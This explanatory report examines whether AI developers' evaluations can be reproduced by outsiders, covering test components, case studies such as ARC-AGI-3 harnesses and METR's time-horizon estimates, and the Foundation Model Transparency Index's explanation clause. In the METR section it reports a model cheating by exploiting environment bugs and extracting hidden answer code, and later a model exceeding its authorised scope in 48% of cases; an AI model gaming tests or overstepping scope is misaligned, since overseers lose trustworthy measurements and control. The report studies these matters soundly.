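# Whether AI developers may explain why an evaluation cannot be reproduced, instead of making it reproducible

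## What outsiders need in order to repeat an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what risks it poses or how well its safeguards work. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run evaluations before they release a model and publish results in a model report, often titled a "model card" or "system card". Developers cite these results to support claims about how dangerous a model is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, complain that many model reports give too little detail about how the tests were run for readers to judge such claims or attempt to replicate the tests. They propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Their standard is an example of a disclosure regime, meaning a law, code, standard or index used to ask developers to publish information and to judge what they publish.

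An evaluation is externally reproducible when the developer has described or released it fully enough for outsiders to repeat it and explain any difference in the result. Two runs seldom agree exactly, so outsiders need to be able to tell whether a difference comes from chance, a changed set-up or an error in the original. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

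### The components of a simple test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Staff write 100 questions, each with a reference answer. A program pastes each question into a prompt template (a fixed block of instructions with a gap for the question), sends the result to the model and stores the reply. A second language model, the grader, compares the reply with the reference answer and awards 1 or 0. Because replies vary, the program asks each question several times. The score is the average mark:

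S = (1 / nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ g(yᵢⱼ, rᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, k the number of tries at each, yᵢⱼ the reply to question i on try j, rᵢ the reference answer and g the grader's mark. The model report might give S as 62%. To get that number again, an outsider needs the evaluation components, the parts used to produce it.

| Component | In this test | What happens to a repeat attempt without it |
|---|---|---|
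| Model version | The exact build of the model, with its safeguards on or off | The outsider may be testing a different model |
| Test items | The 100 questions and reference answers | The outsider has to write new questions, which may be easier or harder |
| Prompts | The template around each question | The outsider guesses the wording, and a bad guess can make an able model look weak |
| Scaffold, or harness | The software around the model; here it only sends and stores text, elsewhere it supplies tools, memory and retry rules | The model may work with fewer tools or fewer chances to correct itself |
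| Settings | Randomness of replies, length limit, reasoning effort, number of tries | Replies may break off early or vary more than in the original |
| Grading method | The grader, its instructions and the rules for averaging | Identical replies can earn different marks |
| Raw outputs | The stored replies and their marks | The outsider cannot recheck the marking or find missing replies |

Of these, the model version is the hardest for an outsider to keep fixed. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran earlier tests of how language models handle mental-health conversations. Results for one test, MentalBench, changed considerably even though the dataset, prompts and nominal models were the same. The study says this was likely due to differences between the versions now available and the original ones. Even a precise model name is not enough. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced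 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one host may store the model's weights at lower precision or accept only shorter texts.

Outsiders also need the evaluation's settings, but published results rarely include them all. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the few basic fields that any rerun needs, including temperature (which controls randomness) and maximum reply length. At least one field was missing in 96.5% of cases. In 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers 0.0%. The database draws on leaderboards and converted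 records, so it may lack settings that a developer put in an appendix. A complete list of settings would still not guarantee identical replies. According to the International Network's guidance, outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because providers process requests in batches.

Grading also adds variation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges the answers of others. Rerunning the same judge on the same prompts and answers moved the total score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. An outsider could therefore match a developer's overall score and still disagree with the developer on about one item in five, which matters if a safety claim depends on particular answers.

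The grading method also includes choices made after the marking. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own ranking of eight model variants and found further results that depended on choices they had not documented, such as how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable. Such a choice can change a headline result even if the model outputs stay the same.

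Raw outputs are useful even when nobody can rerun the test. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks eighteen models by how repetitive their writing is, and provides the models' stored texts and the scoring program. Anyone who runs the program on those texts gets exactly the published mechanical scores. Nobody can regenerate the texts exactly, because the project lacks a run manifest (a record of how each run took place) and a fixed software environment. But readers can see from the stored texts that one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, which they could not have learned from a score alone.

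### Three meanings of "repeating" a test

Sources define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each collect new data on the same question. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of such definitions, includes one that roughly reverses these meanings, so that reproducibility requires changes and replicability avoids them. It is therefore safer to describe what the outsider does than to rely on either term.

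**Rerunning the same test on the same model** requires every component in the table except the raw outputs, which are useful for explaining a mismatch. A rerun can expose a software bug, an arithmetic error or a lucky run that the developer chose to publish. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement for ordinary computation, but with a hosted language model an outsider has to accept agreement within a stated margin. A successful rerun does not show that the test measures what it should. For example, if the answer key for the protocol questions contains errors, the rerun will repeat them.

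To build a comparable test from a description, an outsider needs to know what the questions were like, how the developer asked them and how the grader marked them, and then writes a new set. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a trade-off in which sharing only a description gives weak reproducibility but strong generalisability. If an independent set of questions yields a similar score, the finding probably does not depend on the quirks of the developer's own set. A different score is harder to interpret. Suppose the new set has 100 questions and the model scores 55% instead of 62%. Even if both sets were drawn from the same pool, the random split of questions between them could give the difference a standard error of as much as 7 points, so this gap is not evidence of a mistake. The National Academies accordingly treat replication as something that may be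 a matter of degree, and call for further investigation when a result fails to replicate.

Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning from a detailed report without running anything. They judge whether the evidence in the report, if accurate, supports the conclusion. The 28 criteria of the STREAM standard serve this purpose, covering, for example, which scores the developer would take as strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it set those thresholds before the test. A careful reader can catch a weak inference this way but has to trust the reported figures.

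McCaslin and colleagues judge only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet their standard if it lets reviewers see the flaws. They also note that even a highly detailed report may not allow outsiders to replicate every result, since the models, scaffolds or evaluations may be private. Conversely, Reuel and colleagues point out that a result with all the fields needed for a rerun may still be poorly documented for someone who wants to know what the score means.

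### Public, shared privately or withheld

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* sets out four degrees of reproducibility, based on which of text, code and data the researchers share. They range from "R1 Description" to "R4 Experiment", which requires all three. The scale fits research in which outsiders can build the model from what the researchers share. A commercial AI model is separate from these materials, and its developer controls access to it. A company could therefore publish the text, code and data of its test while no outsider had access to the version it tested.

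Asking about each component separately is more useful, since a developer can publish it, share it privately with chosen parties or withhold it. In the protocol test, the company might publish its prompt template, settings and grading instructions, give the questions to a government institute under a confidentiality agreement, and keep the model version without safeguards to itself. The public could then build a comparable test. The institute could run the original questions, but only on the version customers use.

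Developers are often least willing to publish the test items. If the questions circulate, later models may train on them and score well from memory, so some evaluators use a held-out test, whose items they keep secret. Questions about weapons can pose an information hazard, meaning that publishing true information could lead to harm. In both cases, developers can still disclose part of the material. The STREAM standard accepts a sample question with major parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For details too sensitive to publish, it recommends an attestation, a signed statement by an independent party that it has seen the withheld material and confirms a stated claim about it.

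### Kinds of evaluation

Evaluations differ in what they test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. A risk evaluation assesses whether an ability or tendency of the model could lead to harm in a given situation, such as when a novice with little money tries to make a pathogen. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other protections hold, including when people try to get around them. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign, calls for reproducible evaluations and has a separate provision on testing whether safety measures work under attack.

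An outsider with an ordinary customer account can try a published safeguard test on the released product, at least until the company changes the product. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often more informative when run on a version of the model with few or no safeguards, because they show what an attacker could obtain after getting past the safeguards. Customers normally have no access to that version, and if they rerun the test on the public product, they may measure how often the model refuses to answer instead of what it knows.

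The protocol test is automated. Software asks the questions and marks the replies, so a second team with the components can rerun it with little effort. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for weaknesses and decide what to try next based on what they have just seen. A second team can receive the same model, instructions and hours, but it will search differently, and if it fails to find a weakness, that does not show the first team was wrong. The first team's transcripts are therefore more useful to a checker than a fresh attempt, because they show whether the weakness was real.

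Human uplift studies compare participants who can use the model with participants who have only existing tools, such as internet search, and often assign people to the two groups at random. An exact rerun is impossible because the same volunteers cannot come to the task fresh a second time. Another team can recruit new participants, but it needs to know who took part in the original study, what tasks they did, how long they had and what help the comparison group received. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives separate suggestions for uplift studies and for benchmarks, alongside others that apply to many types of test. The first version of the STREAM standard covers benchmarks and does not claim to be sufficient for red-teaming or human trials. A requirement that evaluations be reproducible therefore means different things for different tests: runnable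 code for a question set, transcripts for a red-teaming exercise, and a full protocol for a trial.

A disclosure regime can require that outsiders be able to reproduce a developer's evaluations, or it can include an explanation clause, which accepts the developer's stated reason in place of disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on openness, included such a clause in 2023. When should a reason be accepted, and what substitute check (verification offered in place of public reproducibility) should the developer have to provide with it?

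## How much a reported result can depend on undisclosed details

How much readers lose under an explanation clause depends on how much the withheld components can affect a result. In several recent cases, changing an ordinary component, such as a memory setting or a marking rule, altered the result enough to change the conclusion.

### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's makers published two scores for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Astra scored 62.7% with the "Standard" harness, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, where it also kept its hidden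 reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on using earlier work.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
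| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter, so a reader who knew only the model and its effort level could not have predicted the score.

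ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its own provider's features. For claims about danger, the Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant, since an attacker would use whatever features are available. Many reports mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the outlet's own launch coverage had done this. The mixed comparison suggests that the score rose nearly thirteenfold, but on the same harness it rose about eightfold.

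The outsider's number is not automatically better, either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes Sol's low scores to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but outsiders can test its explanation using information that endangers no one, since the games and ARC Prize's testing code are public and any developer can switch on the same two settings.

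### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

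In June 2026 METR (2026) tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to mark such runs, and it published the outcome of three rules:

- Under its standard method, which marks cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
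- With the cheating runs discarded, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours.

The lowest figure is about one and a half eight-hour days of work for a person, and the highest is more than six working weeks. The spread is wide partly because few tasks are long enough to separate strong models. After METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

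METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but readers have no evidence of this beyond METR's own statement.

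The gap came from the grading method. Publishing a rule for scoring cheating is harmless, and without it a reader shown only "11.3 hours" would not suspect that 270 hours was possible. Full transcripts are a harder case, because some would reveal the hidden tests and spoil the tasks for later models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data for the time-horizon series as a whole, so outsiders can try other ways of analysing the runs.

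### Developers' figures that outsiders could not match

In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI, the institute that runs the benchmark, ran its own test and in April 2025 reported a score closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* lists three possible causes that Epoch suggested: a more powerful scaffold, more computing time, and a different selection of problems (180 in the earlier set, 290 in the later one). ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the released model was a different one. OpenAI replied that it had tuned o3 for speed, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). So up to four components may have differed, and nobody outside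 OpenAI could work out how much each contributed. Epoch had already faced this problem with a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment on that result: "We lack full insight into their methods."

OpenAI could have named the problem set, the computing budget and the exact model without endangering anyone. Its scaffold may have had commercial value, which is a reason for withholding it other than safety. On its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, Epoch AI now publishes its full prompt, its limit of a million tokens (word fragments) per problem and its code, while keeping all but twelve of the benchmark's 338 problems private. Epoch was not a fully independent checker, because OpenAI had commissioned the original 300 problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges.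 In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the base set, so even two matching scores in 2025 could both have been wrong.

Another dispute from April 2025 was only about which version of a model was tested. Meta had entered a variant of its Llama 4 model on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted to promoting scores for a version other than the one it gave developers. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later conceded that the company had "fudged" them, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Meta was already giving away a closely related model, so it is hard to see how releasing the variant too, or prominently explaining how it differed, would have caused harm.

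Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented content, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured competitors. OpenAI gave a specific reason for one change. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test had risen from 5.5% to 11.5% because the higher result used a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. For the other changes, OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model checkpoint, scaffold and run.

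That explanation is plausible in general, but readers cannot test it on the hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. If the 4.2% and 2% came from separate samples of 100 questions each, the gap would be smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points. With 1,000 questions each, it would be nearly three standard errors. Sol's rate fell and recovered at the same times as Astra's, which points more to a change in the set-up or grading than to chance. Publishing the number of questions would reveal nothing about their content. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who does not find late changes surprising, proposed that companies report what changed about the test when they revise a score.

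### The study of 69 papers

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) is the source of a widely repeated finding that, of 69 papers using OpenAI models, only five had code that ran and none reproduced fully. The denominators in this finding need careful reading.

The team collected 85 articles with language-model experiments from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. It found 78 by searching one conference and took the other seven from the second, where it considered only papers with a badge for sharing their materials. Of these 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed at first to come with complete, executable code and data. After a closer look, the team excluded 13 of the 18 for reasons such as missing scripts, conflicting software versions and models that OpenAI had retired. It then ran the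 remaining five studies up to 30 times each, within a budget of $500 per study, and counted a published value as reproducible if it fell inside the 95% interval of the rerun values.

Of the five papers the team could test, two reproduced in part and three did not reproduce. The team could not test the other 64, so their results may be right or wrong.

Some of the gaps among the five were large. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages. In 15 reruns, the average never exceeded 56%. The paper had not specified the GPT-4 version, so the team had to pick one, and also had to rebuild the software environment. The difference in version probably explains the gap, but this is unproven. In another paper, a new prompting method had outperformed a simpler one. In the reruns, it kept a slight lead for Java but fell behind for Python and PHP,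 which changes the paper's practical advice.

The partial successes are also weaker evidence of reproducibility than they sound. In one, the model's precision under a single configuration ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, so a wide range of published values would have counted as reproduced. The badges were little help, because half the materials that reviewers had certified as reusable failed to meet the badge's requirements a year later.

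Most of the missing details were mundane, and disclosing a version number or a list of software packages is not hazardous. Of the 85 articles, 35 supplied no code or data, eight did not identify the model beyond a label such as "ChatGPT", and only 29 reported the temperature. But these are academic papers from two conferences, and Angermeir and colleagues did not ask the original researchers for help, so the figures do not measure the quality of AI companies' own model reports.

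Other work supports the idea that sharing materials makes results easier to reproduce. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies and had to drop eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. This is a correlation, and researchers who share code may simply be more careful. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports a more direct test. Coding agents tried to reproduce machine-learning research from prepared packages, and the researchers removed one component at a time. Success fell most when they removed the code or the instructions for setting up the software environment.

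### How often the details are missing

In Reuel and colleagues' database of AI evaluations, the maximum reply length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, every result lacked the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits. A scaffold can alter the score most in these tests, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

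Developers sometimes report a score without saying which metric it uses. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard summary for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and lists the metric as "N.A." for six of the model's eleven capability scores.

In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results reported by only one party. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of results diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. Counted across all pairs with more than one reporter, the share that diverged was 7.2%. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of these divergences are probably due to chance.

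All the disputes described here came to light because someone could check the result. ARC Prize and Epoch held the test items, METR had access to the model and kept the runs, and Forlini had archived copies of a web page. These cases therefore don't show how often unchecked results are wrong. Such results could be wrong less often than checked ones, because outsiders tend to recheck claims that already look surprising, or more often, if developers take less care over figures that nobody else can test.

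The uncertainty extends to safety claims. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported results from its own new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. The improvement may be real, but such figures depend on what the grader counts, as METR's three time horizons do. OpenAI could publish the grading rule without helping attackers.

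## The index that gave credit for an explanation

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, October 2023) allowed developers to earn credit for a reproducible evaluation by explaining why the evaluation could not be reproduced. The index scored ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It assessed one flagship model per developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, against 100 yes-or-no indicators, which ranged from the data and labour used to build the model to its effects on users.

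Five of the indicators concerned the reproducibility of evaluations, one each for capabilities, unintentional harm (such as bias), intentional harm (such as fraud or weapons design), mitigations and trustworthiness. Mitigations are measures that reduce a model's risks, so testing them is a kind of safeguard evaluation. Trustworthiness includes reliability and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

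### The routes to a point

Developers could earn the point for Indicator 45, on capability evaluations, in several ways. They could publish the test data, or describe it well enough for an outsider to build a "reasonable facsimile". In either case, they also had to describe their procedure in enough detail for someone to resolve the discrepancy if an outsider got a different result. The scorers assumed that results on standard benchmarks were reproducible. If an evaluation was not reproducible, "a justification by the model developer for why it is not possible" might be enough to earn the point. The other four indicators had almost the same explanation clause.

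The facsimile route allows outsiders to build a comparable test, but not to check the original questions and answer key.

The assumption about standard benchmarks was generous. A public benchmark fixes the test items and often the marking, but the developer still chooses the harness, the settings and the model version. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that there was no consensus standard for what makes an evaluation externally reproducible, so they had to set their own.

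The explanation clause was strict if "not possible" is taken literally, because the phrase then excludes a developer that could publish its test but prefers not to. But the notes to the indicator list no acceptable reasons, and the word "may" left the decision to the scorers. The clause did not require a developer to name the components it withheld, publish the rest or offer a substitute check.

Comparing developers' results in the index is one way to test a claim of impossibility. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if a company's competitors already disclose something, doing the same is unlikely to seriously damage its business. Five developers earned the point for reproducible capability evaluations, so a sixth that called this impossible would have had to explain why its case was different. The comparison doesn't help where no developer scored, as with mitigations.

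Developers could earn points elsewhere in the index by reporting that they did not do something. For example, a developer that stated that it did not mitigate its model's risks earned the point for describing its mitigations. This is reasonable, because readers learn what they wanted to know. But when a developer explains why nobody can repeat an evaluation, readers still don't know whether repeating it would give the same result.

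### Full marks or nothing

Each indicator was worth 0 or 1. Bommasani and colleagues chose this system because it is simpler and leaves less room for subjective judgement, though they accepted that it could leave out valuable information. Two researchers scored every developer separately, agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

For the reproducibility indicators, the system had an odd effect:

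| What the developer published about its evaluations | Point |
|---|---|
| The test items and a sufficient account of the procedure | 1 |
| A description good enough to build similar items, and a sufficient account of the procedure | 1 |
| Results on standard benchmarks | 1 |
| An explanation that the scorers accepted | 1 |
| Prompts and settings, but neither the items nor an adequate description of them, and no explanation | 0 |

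A developer with an accepted explanation earned as much credit as one that had published everything, and more than one that had published most of its components without explaining why it withheld the rest. Suppose a company keeps the questions in its laboratory-protocol test secret because they could help someone build a weapon. That reason does not justify withholding the reply limit or the grading instructions, but the scorers could not give half a point for releasing those. Once the scorers had accepted the reason for withholding the questions, the company could not raise its score by publishing anything else.

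The published scores don't show the difference either. A 1 in the results table can mean that the test is public or that the developer explained why it is private. To find out which, readers would have to look up the team's written justification for the score.

Five points out of 100 could affect the ranking because some developers were very close together. Stability AI finished one point behind OpenAI, and the two would have tied without a reproducibility point that only OpenAI received.

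One safeguard was that the team used only information that developers had made public by 15 September 2023. Companies could contest their scores, and eight of the ten did, but they had to cite public information, so a private explanation to the team could not earn them a point.

### The results for ten developers

The table shows how many developers earned a point for reporting an evaluation and how many for making it reproducible.

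| Subject of the evaluation | Reported an evaluation | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 | 5 |
| Unintentional harm | 2 | 2 |
| Intentional harm | 0 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 4 | 0 |
| Trustworthiness | 3 | 2 |

Developers earned 10 of the 50 available reproducibility points. Five of these were for capabilities, and went to Meta, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Inflection reported capability evaluations but did not earn the reproducibility point for them.

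Bommasani and colleagues say that Cohere and AI21 Labs got the two trustworthiness points because they used HELM, an established benchmark. OpenAI did not get one because its description of its calibration tests was unclear. Standard benchmarks probably account for most of the capability points too, since the team expected results on broad benchmarks to satisfy the indicator for capability evaluations.

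The indicator for mitigations was the only one of the five without the assumption about standard benchmarks. It was also harder to satisfy, because developers usually show that a mitigation works by comparing the protected model with a baseline. That baseline may be an unprotected version, which outsiders can seldom use. An explanation clause might be reasonable for this kind of obstacle. But Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported evaluations of their mitigations, and none earned the reproducibility point. Either they had published no explanation or the scorers did not accept one.

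GPT-4's result for intentional harm looks like a contradiction, because it earned the point for a reproducible evaluation but not the point for having carried out an evaluation. The explanation clause could explain this, if the scorers accepted a reason from OpenAI for why its tests could not be reproduced. Alternatively, the scorers may have found OpenAI's tests well described but not rigorous enough. To count as an evaluation, a test had to measure the model's behaviour precisely, and the developer had to report the results by the time of release. The reproducibility indicator did not repeat those conditions. The result could also be a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues note in their discussion that only OpenAI scored on reproducibility for intentional harm, but they do not explain how.

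OpenAI had publicly cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's architecture and training data. Those reasons concern how the company built the model, so a reader cannot assume that the scorers also applied them to the company's tests of it.

No point in the 2023 results can be firmly traced to an explanation. The discussion of the results doesn't link any point to one, and GPT-4's odd pair of scores is at most a hint that an explanation earned credit. The scoring materials are in the Foundation Model Transparency Index repository, and the justifications for individual scores might give a definite answer. Until someone identifies such a case, the clause is best treated as a rule under which an excuse could have earned a point.

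### The objection that the index rewarded paperwork

Within days of the index's publication, Lambert (2023), writing with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, criticized it at length in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. They do not single out the explanation clause, but several of their arguments against the index as a whole apply to that clause.

They mainly object that a score encourages companies to optimise it. They argue that a company can hire staff to produce a document for every item on the list without discussing any of the items seriously. They also calculate that a developer could release its data, model and evaluation procedures, which researchers usually regard as the core of transparency, and still score as low as 30%. An explanation clause makes the score easier to optimise, because a company can write a justification without changing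 its evaluations.

Lambert and his co-authors also object to the way the index splits one question into several. For unintentional harm, it used separate indicators for whether the developer had evaluated the harm and whether others could repeat the evaluation, which they see as levels of a single answer. GPT-4's result for intentional harm supports their view, because on a single scale with a reproducible evaluation at the top, a developer could not reach the top without having an evaluation.

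The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to institutions involved in it. They rescored it at 87% and listed information that they believed the team had missed, including some in the model's research paper. Their complaint that the team did not report how much scores changed after companies objected is only partly right. The 2023 paper reports that the eight companies each contested 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points on average. The companies' correspondence with the team was private, so outsiders could not see which arguments had persuaded the team.

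Lambert reports that Shayne Longpre, a member of the index team, privately acknowledged to him that the method had flaws, but said the team had preferred to do something about transparency anyway.

The next edition, in May 2024, kept the same 100 indicators, but the team now asked developers to submit reports on their own practices. Of the 19 developers asked, 14 did. This made the explanation clause easier to use, because a company could now write a justification for the index and have it count as public information. As in 2023, it is unclear whether any company earned a reproducibility point by giving an explanation.

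The 2024 reports give some evidence on the critics' broader claim. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and that the mean score rose from 37 to 58. Several companies gave substantive information by disclosing for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Others gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data, which is also informative but required no change in their practices.

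### A narrower question in 2025

The team rewrote the indicators for the 2025 edition. The new capabilities indicator measures whether the developer discloses "code and prompts" that allow an external reproduction of the evaluation, and matching indicators cover risks and mitigations. This criterion is more concrete than the one in 2023, because code can show how a developer ran and marked its tests, and a scorer can check whether the code is there.

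The 2025 definitions do not mention explanations, but that alone does not prove that the team dropped the clause. In 2023, the clause appeared only in the longer notes on how to award each point, not in the one-line definitions.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found that the companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Only some companies let third-party evaluators assess their models before release.

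It is tempting to set this finding beside the 2023 results and conclude that developers have become more secretive about their tests. The editions are too different for that:

- The question changed. In 2023 a developer could score with a standard benchmark or a good description, whereas the 2025 definition asks for code and prompts.
- The team merged risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one group, so a single indicator now covers what three reproducibility indicators covered in 2023.
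- Only six companies appear in both editions. Newcomers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.
- In 2023 the team searched for all the information itself. In 2025 some companies submitted reports and others did not.

The same caution applies to the fall in the overall average, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies did become less open on questions that stayed the same. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. But the two years cannot be compared this way on reproducibility, because the test changed.

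### One sentence for many questions

The 2025 reports also show how companies explain withholding information. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses the same sentence for 23 of its first 36 indicators, stating that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Those 23 mostly concern training data and computing resources, not evaluations. The sentence covers the languages in the training data, the cost of the model and the water used in training, so it cannot explain what is sensitive about any one of them.

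It is unclear who wrote the sentence. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic, whose reports the index team prepared. But parts of the Anthropic report are clearly in the company's voice. On basic model properties, for example, it reads "We think we should receive this point", and another answer calls an indicator repetitive. The scorers' comments also treat the stock sentence as a statement by the developer. Other passages read like the index team's work, such as those that introduce an extract as coming from "the most relevant document". The team engaged with companies to clarify their practices before settling the scores, so the most likely explanation is that the team compiled a draft and Anthropic then added comments and reasons.

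The sentence earned no credit, whoever wrote it, and all 23 of those indicators scored 0. On 22 of them, the scorers noted that the developer had explained why it was not disclosing the information. A more specific reason also earned no credit where the rules did not allow for one. Anthropic declined to publish an organisation chart partly because it could put staff who work on sensitive parts of the model at risk, and that indicator also scored 0.

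Google, which submitted its own report, gave a fuller answer to the first question, on how it acquires data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that the company used "most of these industry methods" and lists the kinds of material it collected, such as web documents, code, images, audio and video. The scorers gave Google 0 because the indicator asked for the methods, and Google had described the material without stating them.

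However, the 2025 rules did accept an explanation on a few indicators, and they specified what it had to contain. A developer that could not measure its energy use, carbon emissions or water use because another party held the data could earn the point by stating what information it lacked and why. This answers a 2023 objection by Lambert and his co-authors that companies renting cloud computers may not know these figures. Scorers could also accept a justification for closing off narrowly defined parts of the training data to outsiders. A developer could score on the indicator for licensed data payments by stating that its contracts prohibited disclosure.

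Anthropic's report uses the stock sentence for all five of these indicators, and all five scored 0. For licensed data, the scorers explained that the company had not claimed that any contract prevented it from sharing the information. That claim would have earned Anthropic the point under the published rule, which does not require a company to show the contract.

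## The reasons developers give, and how much each one excuses

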